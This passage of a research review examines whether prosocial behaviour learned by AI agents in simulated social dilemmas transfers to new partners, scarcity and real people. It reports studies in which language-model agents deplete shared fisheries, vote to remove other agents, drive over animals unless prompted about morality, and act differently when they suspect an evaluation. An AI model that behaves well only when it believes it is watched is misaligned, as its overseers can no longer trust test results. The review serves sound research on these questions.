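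Their own method, DRIVE, calculates the payments from the rewards themselves. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that reward, and both sides adjust their rewards accordingly. In the example, a lone defector ends up with −3 and its victim with 0, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. If all the payoffs are multiplied by ten, the adjustments also grow tenfold.

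The researchers tested DRIVE in several games, including an orchard with 12 agents, and changed the rewards during training in four ways. DRIVE agents kept cooperating when one schedule raised rewards fivefold and when another cut them to about 2% of their original size. They faltered under a schedule that repeatedly pushed rewards towards zero, but soon recovered. In the orchard, MATE did slightly better than DRIVE when rewards were constant, but when rewards changed, its agents kept cooperating only under the fivefold increase.

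This is a narrower change than scarcity. Each schedule altered all agents' rewards in the same way, so the relative temptation to overharvest stayed the same. The agents also kept learning and exchanging payments throughout. The results therefore show that the payment scheme was robust to these changes, but Altmann and colleagues did not test whether the agents would show restraint without it. The scheme also relies on honest reports, since a false one could penalise a cooperator unfairly.

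Agents may also cooperate as conditions worsen without any payments or concern for others. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed a game whose environment is either productive or degraded. Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner a benefit, b_A in the productive state and a smaller b_B in the degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state in the next round, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Suppose two players always cooperate and one of them defects once. It saves c now, but in the next round its partner's help is worth b_B instead of b_A. Steady cooperation is therefore in each player's own interest if

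γ > c / (b_A − b_B)

where γ is the discount factor. If cooperating costs 1 and the benefits are 3 and 1.5, a player needs a discount factor above 0.67. If the degraded state is nearly as good as the productive one, with a benefit of 2.5, no discount factor is high enough. A mild decline can thus be worse for cooperation than a severe one.

Geng and colleagues also studied a version in which groups pay into a common fund that multiplies contributions by r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one. With a discount factor of γ, steady cooperation is stable only in groups smaller than r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With multipliers of 4 and 2 and a γ of 0.9, the limit is 5.8, so the largest group that can sustain cooperation has five members. This fits the result from the simulated orchard, where only small self-interested groups kept the harvest going.

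By this analysis, a far-sighted selfish agent may hold back when a resource is fragile, so tests under scarcity especially need a control group trained without the ethical reward.

### Levels of transfer without a test

The table sorts these studies by the level of transfer they address.

| Level | Tests with learning switched off | Studies in which agents kept learning |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts | None | None |
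| New partners | Melting Pot and its contest; the mixed orchard groups of Willis and colleagues | Both studies of moral agents by Tennant and colleagues |
| Changed scarcity or temptation | None | Altmann and colleagues, for the size of rewards only; Geng and colleagues, for an environment that degrades and recovers |
| Different dilemma with the same moral point | None | None |
| Different medium or the real world | None | None |

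The studies of punishment and the self-interest thresholds don't appear as separate tests because they concern how agents learn to cooperate. Even in the tests with new partners, none of the agents with learning switched off had a maximin reward or a limit on violations. They had trained on shared rewards or entered a contest for high scores.

Researchers could easily test fixed agents under scarcity by taking the prosocial agents from the open orchard and slowing the regrowth of apples. Testing them in a different dilemma is harder because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, researchers can't simply move a policy trained on one substrate to another, where the agent's observations and available actions may differ.

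## Evidence from language-model agents

Unlike a policy trained in a grid world, a language model can read about a payoff table, a lake or a cornfield and answer in words, so researchers can put the same model in a new dilemma without rebuilding it.

A language model has already learned from text how people talk about harm and fairness, whereas an orchard agent starts with neither concept and can learn to leave apples for others only from its rewards. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, suggest that rewards in a small game might therefore adjust concepts the model already has, and that the change could carry over to situations outside the game. But this prior learning also makes results harder to interpret, since a model may cooperate in a familiar dilemma just because the textbook answer was in its training data.

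### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant and colleagues, who had previously trained moral agents from scratch, fine-tuned (trained further) Gemma2-2b-it, a small open Google model with about two billion parameters. In each round, the model read a payoff table and both players' last moves, then chose "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The researchers left the game's name out of the prompt to discourage memorised answers. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 0.

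The researchers compared several rewards:

- The game reward was the model's own points.
- The deontological reward was −3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and otherwise 0.
- The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points.
- The combined reward was the model's own points, minus 3 for the same breach.

The researchers trained five models on each reward for 1,000 episodes, mainly against a partner that copied the model's previous move. With the deontological reward, the models almost never defected against a cooperator, and with the utilitarian reward, they cooperated. With the game reward, they defected nearly every time. This was a poor strategy even for a selfish player, because against this partner steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while steady defection earns 4 points once and then 1 a round.

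### The same models in other games

After training, the researchers tested the models in the prisoner's dilemma and four other games against a partner that moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received.

The deontological models had very little regret by their own standard in all five games. They mostly defected against defectors but almost never against cooperators. The utilitarian models did better than the others by the utilitarian standard in most games, but did badly in Defective Coordination, where each player gets 4 if both "defect", 1 if both "cooperate", and nothing if they choose differently.

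The payoffs show that the other games could reveal little. The table gives the two players' average combined payoff per round when the partner moves at random.

| Game | Model always cooperates | Model always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1.0 | 4.0 |

In the first four games, a model that always cooperates does at least as well for the pair as one that always defects. Only Defective Coordination clearly distinguishes a habit of cooperating from concern for the pair's total, and the utilitarian models kept cooperating in that game, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models learned a bias towards cooperation because mutual cooperation was always best for the pair in training.

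The deontological result has a similar weakness. In Defective Coordination, "defecting" betrays nobody, because it is the only way for both players to get 4. A model that avoids "defecting" after its partner has "cooperated" is therefore following a rule that no longer protects anyone.

### Signs that the models learned labels

When Tennant and colleagues restored the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models trained on the game reward appeared very moral and the morally trained models appeared less moral, because both kept choosing the labels they had learned to choose.

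The new labels in the main test don't fully solve this problem, because the lower number still meant "cooperate". The position of the actions in the payoff table also mattered. When the researchers reversed both its rows and its columns, the selfish models appeared more cooperative than the moral ones, because the models still picked the action in the same place. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

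One prompt described an everyday dilemma without points, in which the model could clean the house with a flatmate or wait for the flatmate to clean alone. The answers were closer to random, but the morally trained models leaned towards cleaning and the selfish ones towards waiting. This could be a small sign of moral transfer, but the deontological models may have leaned towards cleaning only because it was labelled "action3", the lower-numbered option. They also tended to choose the lower-numbered action when the labels had no meaning.

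*MoralReason*, a 2025 study of moral training for language models, argues that the experiment's training and test games are too similar to prove generalisation. The experiment does show that a model with learning switched off can apply a rule to unfamiliar payoffs, which none of the grid-world studies tested. It doesn't show that the model understood the rule's moral point. A stronger experiment would shuffle labels and positions throughout training, then include more test games in which "cooperating" is the worse choice for everyone.

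### Fishing without moral training

Other researchers have tested how language models without moral fine-tuning treat a shared resource. The best-known simulation is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month without depleting it. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

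Most models emptied the lake almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, lasting the full 12 months in 53% of runs across the three versions, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource 22% more than those that could. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

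Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. They added a sentence to each agent's memory that applied universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. This extended survival by four months on average. However, the sentence also stated how much the agents could take before the stock began to shrink, so the number may have helped more than the moral idea. *Theory of Scene* (2026) omits the sentence from its own version because the agents are supposed to produce that reasoning themselves.

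As in the orchards, a healthy stock is weak evidence of concern for others. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple learners with no language sustained the same lake's fish stock for 12 months. Agents in one group caught an average of 113 tons each but shared the fish unequally. Agents trained with the Kant-Q rule, which learns a single action for everyone, each caught the maximum sustainable 120 tons.

### The same dilemma described differently

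In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment and found the same pattern of successes and failures. Of the newer models they also tested, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fishery for 12 months without the universalization sentence, while GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without it and 12 with it.

They then rewrote the fishery as a shared house filling with rubbish that agents must put in effort to remove. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but of the 11 models they tried in both, three lasted the full 12 months in every fishery run and eight did so in every rubbish run. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up the human custom of rotating chores.

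This is consistent with a simulation drawing on habits that a model already has. It also suggests that cooperation may not transfer between tasks, since a small model that shares the cleaning may still empty the lake. The comparison uses only a few runs per model, but the gap is large.

The experiments also included mixed groups. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished in the first month, then cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived. When it joined four GPT-4-turbo agents instead, the lake lasted less than four months on average. Whether an agent limits its catch can thus depend heavily on which models it fishes with.

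### Newer models and a shrinking lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight more recent models in a harder fishery. Each agent needed 7 tons a month, and any agent that couldn't cover this from its catch and savings starved and left the game for good. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 months and nobody starved.

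The lake either stays at 100 tons or shrinks to 65 or 56 tons. At 65 tons, it can sustainably supply 32.5 tons a month, but the agents need 35, so they have to save fish from the early months. At 56 tons, it can supply only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents. The table gives the percentage of successful runs out of five for each model in each condition.

| Model | 100 tons, no laws | 100 tons, laws | Shrinks to 65, laws | Shrinks to 56, laws |
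|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 52.5 | 75 | 5 | 2.5 |

Laws appeared to help when fish were plentiful but not when the lake shrank, and the improvement is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with a constant lake and never with a shrinking one, so behaviour that looks sustainable in one condition can fail in a harsher one.

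In some of these failures, the agents took too little. With a constant lake and no laws, Mistral Large 3 preserved the lake in every run, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived, and the rest starved. Extreme greed was rare, as at most about 1% of catches exceeded what the whole group could sustainably take. When agents emptied the lake, it was because their individually modest catches added up to too much.

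The votes show more directly how agents weighed their own interests against others'. Once the lake could no longer feed everyone, some agents proposed laws to remove members. These agents generally supported their own proposals more when the law would remove somebody else. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85% of the time when the preview named another agent for removal, and 3% when it named Qwen itself. But neither selfishness nor self-sacrifice was a stable trait of these models. In a separate experiment with a fixed law, changing one sentence in the prompt could move approval of self-removal from 2.5% to 91%.

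Agents shared more readily when the group had reserves. When Rehm started the group with 100 tons in a common treasury, 11 of 40 runs succeeded even with the smallest lake, and in ten of those the agents kept all five members alive by redistributing the savings.

### The price of sparing an animal

In a fishery simulation, an agent's restraint can reflect moral concern, foresight or coordination. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) separates these better with a farm task that measures how much an agent will give up to avoid harming an animal. Two tractors, both driven by the same language model, bring corn to a barn. An autopilot steers each tractor, but stops when an animal blocks the way and prompts the model to choose what to do. The model can drive over the animal without penalty, use a little fuel to swerve around it, or leave the pasture at a larger penalty.

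Swerving usually uses 2 units of fuel from a tank of 208, but uses none in about 22% of cases. No tractor ran out of fuel. Hitting a rock uses 10 units, and every model avoided almost all the rocks, so the models could use the controls and take fuel use into account.

Brazilek and colleagues tested nine models for 30 shifts each. One briefing told the model that its crew would be scored on crops, teamwork and "morality", which it left undefined. A neutral briefing left out morality. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the obstacle.

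| Model | Animals, morality briefing | Animals, neutral briefing | Hay bales, morality briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
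| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

With the morality briefing, most models treated a pig very differently from a hay bale, though nobody had told them that animals mattered. Their existing concept of moral conduct included animals, but they hardly acted on it unless the briefing mentioned morality, even though the neutral briefing also told them to treat the consequences as real. They also needed to reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of the animals despite the morality briefing.

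Some models killed animals more often when the penalty for swerving was larger. Sonnet 5 killed in 17% of encounters when the penalty was 1 unit and in 38.7% when it was 8. GPT-5.6 Terra also killed more often as the penalty rose, but it still spared at least 95% of the animals. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues take as a sign that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property.

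Details of the briefing unrelated to animals or ethics also changed the results. When the researchers removed a section of four bullet points on how to drive, Sonnet 5's rate fell to about 3% and Gemini's to about 4%. Filler text of the same length didn't raise Gemini's rate again, so length alone wasn't the cause. The ranking of the models in the middle of the table therefore means little, although the highest and lowest rankings held.

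The models' restraint towards animals also didn't extend to property. Every model took some of a neighbour's corn under both briefings. GPT-5.6 Terra took an average of three of the neighbour's five crops per shift, while sparing nearly every animal. Brazilek and colleagues think this is because the game presented an explicit choice about each animal but listed the neighbour's corn as an ordinary destination. An agent that behaves well when someone points out a dilemma may therefore fail to notice one by itself.

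### Policies written by an AI researcher

Language models can also write the rules that other agents follow. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 act as a researcher, repeatedly revising the instructions and tools that a second language model used to write a harvesting program. Claude kept the changes that improved a fixed score. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, the program controlled ten agents, and the score was either the group's total reward or the reward of the worst-off agent (maximin).

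The AI researcher added an explicit mechanism for dividing the work fairly, usually a rota, in every run where the goal was maximin and in none where it was total reward. The rota gives each agent the number (agent number + shifts completed) mod 10. A program can then send the agents with the lowest numbers to clean, so that the duty rotates through the group.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, equality was 0.98 under maximin and 0.55 under total reward. Sharing the work fairly in this game lowered the group's total reward by only 1%. The worst-off agent earned 290, whereas it had finished below zero under the original hand-designed setup.

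These agents had no interests of their own to restrain. As Gallego points out, one program controlled all ten and could see the whole map, which turned the dilemma into a scheduling problem. He scored the programs only on new random versions of the same game, so the results don't show whether a program that assigns cleaning fairly would also treat agents fairly in an orchard or a fishery.

### Narrow and broad moral training

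In the matrix games, training on one dilemma transferred imperfectly to closely similar ones. Research on larger models suggests that transfer depends on the kind of training. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. When they trained a model on cases resembling a test of misconduct, its score on that test improved, but its conduct in separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas transferred further, reducing the model's own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

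One plausible explanation is that a model can pass a familiar test by learning its surface features, as the Gemma models learned labels and positions. Training on advice about many different problems offers fewer such shortcuts and requires the model to say what is at stake. A developer who wants a model to fish with restraint might therefore do better to train it on ethical advice and use the fishery only for testing. None of the studies above tested this approach with a shared resource.

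Broad training does not guarantee transfer either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is Lindsey's general assessment rather than the result of a single experiment, but his team studies how these models work internally.

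### When a model suspects a test

Unlike an orchard agent trained from scratch, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. If it does, its behaviour in the simulation is evidence only of how it acts in situations it identifies as simulations.

When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet 5 that its shift was an evaluation, without mentioning animals, the share of animals it drove over fell from 19.0% to 10.1%. Haiku 4.5's rate did not change significantly. When they told the models that their treatment of animals would be scored, both models' rates fell below 1%.

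The 19.0% may underestimate Sonnet 5's rate when it does not suspect a test. If it had suspected a test in half of the original encounters and behaved in those as it did when told, its rate in the other half would have to be about 28% to produce the 19.0% average.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In one encounter, DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned that killing an animal was acceptable because this was only a game. Across the models, Brazilek and colleagues found that describing the task as a game or simulation didn't predict whether a model would spare the animals, which is some evidence that suspicion didn't cause the differences between models. But a model's written reasoning may omit factors that affect its choice, so researchers can't discard the episodes in which it mentions a test and assume the rest show how it would behave in real life.

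## Evidence from human participants

People are harder for an agent to work with than other trained agents are. They differ from one another, bring habits from outside the game, and may change their behaviour when they learn that a partner is a machine. Researchers also can't retrain people to suit the agent.

An agent can harvest alongside people, as in the orchard games, or allocate the resource among them, like a manager who sets quotas. Harvesting tests whether the agent holds back when it would gain by taking more. An allocator takes nothing for itself, so it has no selfish option to resist. Most of the human evidence concerns allocators. It is good evidence of whether a policy learned in simulation works on people, but weak evidence of whether agents learn regard for others.

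### People in the river-cleaning game

Researchers had studied agents playing Clean Up for years before they tested how people play it. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the other, players couldn't tell the others apart. People cleaned far more, and gathered more apples, when they were identifiable.

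The researchers also trained agents that cared about their reputation. Each agent's extra reward was

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is the amount the agent has recently cleaned, c̄ is the group's average, α is between 2.4 and 3.0, and β is between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent that cleans 2 units less than average loses about 5.4 points, and one that cleans 2 units more loses about 0.4.

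These agents also cleaned more when they were identifiable. That is weak support for the model, because the reward depends on information that the anonymous condition scrambled. Both people and agents shared the work by taking turns rather than by dividing the river into territories. This is better evidence, because turn-taking was not part of the reward.

Hughes and colleagues point out that most earlier rewards for cooperation, including the inequity aversion of the 2018 study, don't depend on the players' identities. Agents with those rewards should cooperate just as well when anonymous, but people cooperated less well. An agent trained with such agents might therefore be badly prepared for a group of anonymous people. This experiment couldn't test that because the people and the agents played separately.

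### Playing with a prosocial agent

The study that comes closest to testing prosocial harvesters with people used Coins, a game for two players of different colours. Each coin matches one player's colour. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained selfish agents, which took everything, and prosocial agents, which learned to leave the other player's coins. They made one agent of each kind clumsy by overriding half of its actions.

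In the first of three studies, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds with the four agents and earned 10 cents a point. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the others and preferred them as partners. In the third study, 301 people each played one round with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. People were more likely to choose the agent if it had seemed warm, and perceived warmth predicted their choice better than their own score did.

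Some people took advantage of the prosocial agents. One participant admitted stealing coins "because it was easy" and felt bad about it, while another tried to take fewer because the agent had been too nice. Guilt may give a kind agent some protection with people that it doesn't have with selfish learners.

The agents had trained only against copies of themselves, yet people could tell the two kinds of agent apart, which suggests that the difference in behaviour carried over to unfamiliar partners. But a high warmth rating doesn't show whether an agent responds to its partner's loss or simply avoids coins of the wrong colour. The game also doesn't test whether an agent would preserve a resource that can run out, because coins keep appearing however many the players take.

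People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap known as the machine penalty. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared agents with selfish, purely cooperative and fair personas in an experiment with 1,152 participants. Only the fair agents, which balanced both sides' interests but slightly favoured their own, overcame the penalty.

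Researchers disagree about how much the label "AI" matters. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) put one programmed player into groups with three people and found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label did not. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 participants, in which people cooperated less with a bot and then also cooperated less with a new human partner. Bots that copied the partner's last move encouraged cooperation. The spillover shows that an agent can affect people it never meets, which none of the ethical rewards in the harvesting simulations takes into account.

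### A common pool with a manager

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports the fullest test of an allocator. Four people share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 flowers. Each round, a manager divides flowers among the players, who each keep some and return the rest. The number returned grows by 40% as it goes back into the pool. If the pool reaches zero, it can't recover.

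The pool stays full if everyone keeps about 29% of what they receive. Suppose the manager divides a full pool equally among four players, giving each 50 flowers. If they all keep 14 and return 36, the pool refills. If one player keeps all 50, the pool falls to about 150 and each player's next share drops to about 38. The player who kept everything gains 36 extra flowers but bears only a quarter of the loss to the pool.

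The researchers designed a family of simple rules for the manager. Player i's share is

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

where R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what player i returned in the previous round, and w sets how equal the division is. With w = 1, everyone gets the same. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned, so somebody who returns nothing gets nothing and can never return anything again. The mixed rule has w = 0.5.

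### Simulated players built from human data

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They recorded 537 games in which groups of four people played under random divisions, a range of w values, and early versions of a learned manager. They then trained neural networks to predict how much a person would return, given the four current offers, what each player had returned in the last round, and the size of the pool. The networks had memory, so their predictions could also depend on earlier rounds.

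The researchers trained the learned manager, another neural network, against these simulated players. It received similar information and chose each player's share and how much to leave in the pool. Its reward was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds. The reward didn't include equality, but the network's design ensured that it treated players alike regardless of their order and began with equal offers.

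### Results with new people

In the first experiment, 640 new participants played in 160 groups of four, with 40 groups under each rule. They played 40 rounds but didn't know the number in advance. The last two columns of the table give the share of games in which the pool lasted to the end with at least one player still taking part, and the share in which it lasted with all four still taking part.

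| Manager | Total the players kept | Gini index | At least one player left | All four left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | Highest of the three simple rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | About 150% more than proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

The last figure is uncertain. Koster and colleagues write that 65% of the learned manager's 40 games lasted and that "55% of these" kept all four players, which would be 36% of all its games. But 55% of the 26 games that lasted isn't a whole number, whereas 55% of 40 is 22, so they may have meant 55% of all games.

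The equal and mixed rules had low inequality mainly because most of their pools collapsed and nobody earned much. Pools lasted about as long under the proportional rule as under the learned manager, with no significant difference. But the proportional rule often preserved the pool by driving players out until one person had it to themselves, much as the only agent with a beam in the 2017 orchard guarded a territory and harvested it sustainably. The learned manager's advantage was that more people stayed in the game and they earned more between them.

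The manager achieved this by changing its policy with the size of the pool. When the pool was low, it gave more to players who returned a lot and cut off those who didn't, usually for one to five rounds. It then made the excluded player a generous offer. When the pool was nearly full, it divided flowers more equally. In simulation, giving the manager false information about the pool's size changed how generous it was, which confirmed the pool's role.

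### A rule that people can understand

Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula by letting w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

The exponent makes the rule almost proportional until the pool is close to full. The value of w is about 0.10 with 180 flowers, 0.32 with 190, and 1 with 200. The researchers chose the exponent by trying many values on the simulated players.

In a second experiment, the formula and the learned manager produced more for the players than the proportional rule. There was no significant difference between the formula and the manager in how much they produced, but the formula had the lowest inequality. The researchers then trained new simulated players on 990 games and a new manager on those players. In a third experiment, with 80 groups for each, the new manager produced a somewhat larger total than the formula but again more inequality.

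Participants clearly preferred the formula. They rated it as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again. This preference may be partly due to the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but described only the learned manager's goal.

The learned manager treated exclusion purely as a means to a higher total, and the people it cut off bore the cost.

### Other policies that moved from simulation to people

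A related study used a similar procedure but had no common pool. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed 16 people in a network. In each of 15 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents' worth of capital per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents' worth. A learned planner then recommended links to make or break, which people could refuse.

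The simulated players were simpler than those in the common-pool study. Each player's chance of cooperating depended on a fixed disposition, the number of neighbours and how many of them had cooperated. The researchers fitted the values for these factors to data from human games.

Groups began with about 70% of players cooperating. By the last round, cooperation was 77.7% with the learned planner, 61.2% with an established method that separates defectors from cooperators, and 42.8% in groups whose links never changed. The learned planner tended to leave defectors with a few neighbours, almost all of whom cooperated. The researchers based a simple "encouragement" rule on this pattern, and in a test on 224 new people it worked about as well as the planner. Another planner, which created equally dense networks but ignored who had cooperated, did not work as well, so the number of links can't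 explain the result.

Two earlier studies dealt with redistribution. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a learned rule for sharing out a group's earnings won majority votes against human-designed rules. *The AI Economist* (2020) trained a tax policy on simulated workers that also learned by reinforcement. With paid participants, the policy roughly matched the strongest existing tax formula in balancing equality and productivity. The researchers simplified the controls and raised the cost of building a house by 50% for these participants, who still often scored lower than the simulated workers.

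### Why the policies worked on people

The common-pool manager most likely succeeded because the simulated players closely resembled the real ones. Their behaviour predicted how much people would keep, how unequal the outcome would be, how many players would stay and when pools would run out. It also predicted the results of the formula, which had not been part of the simulated players' training data.

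Programs that only seem humanlike can be poor substitutes for people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that people and GPT agents reacted in opposite ways to the same warning in a road-choice game. An allocator trained on those agents could learn the wrong response. Still, the tax policy worked fairly well without simulated workers fitted to human data, and none of these studies trained the same allocator on players with and without this fitting to measure how much it helps.

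The test was also close to the training. New participants played the same game, with the same pool, growth rate and group size, and came from the same recruitment website. Koster and colleagues had already noticed the manager's strength in exploratory games with people before the first experiment. They left out games in which someone dropped out, about 10% of the total, so the results don't cover groups that lose a member. The experiments therefore show transfer to new partners, but not to a different dilemma.

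### Longer periods, higher stakes and other games

Koster and colleagues tested whether people learn to exploit a manager once they know it well. They had 80 groups play three games in a row, each lasting at least 25 rounds. Players' total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new learned manager and fell under the proportional rule, even though the instructions for that rule explained that keeping 29% was sustainable.

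This is encouraging because other ways of promoting cooperation have worn off quickly. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave 1,283 people AI assistants that urged them to contribute to a group goal, and the benefit faded after a few rounds. When the assistants encouraged selfishness, the effect was larger and lasted longer. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) found that setting a low default harvest only temporarily reduced what people took from a common pool. A manager's effect may last longer because it keeps changing what each player can gain, whereas a message or a default leaves the incentive to act selfishly unchanged. But three games in one sitting are a short trial compared with years of managing a fishery.

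Participants played for small amounts of real money. Each flower a player kept was worth 0.8 pence, so keeping an entire opening share of 50 earned at most 40 pence. People whose income depended on the pool might take fewer risks, or put more effort into finding the manager's weaknesses. All the participants came from the UK and the USA.

Players also couldn't take flowers that the manager hadn't offered, whereas people fishing a real lake can ignore their quota. Real resources may also consist of many small, overlapping pools. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains an allocator for that case, but only with simulated players.

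There is less evidence from people about agents that harvest, because none of these experiments put people into a simulated orchard or fishery with agents trained on a maximin reward or a limit on violations. Researchers could start by replacing some of the background players in a Melting Pot orchard with people, and measuring both what the agents do and how much those people can harvest.
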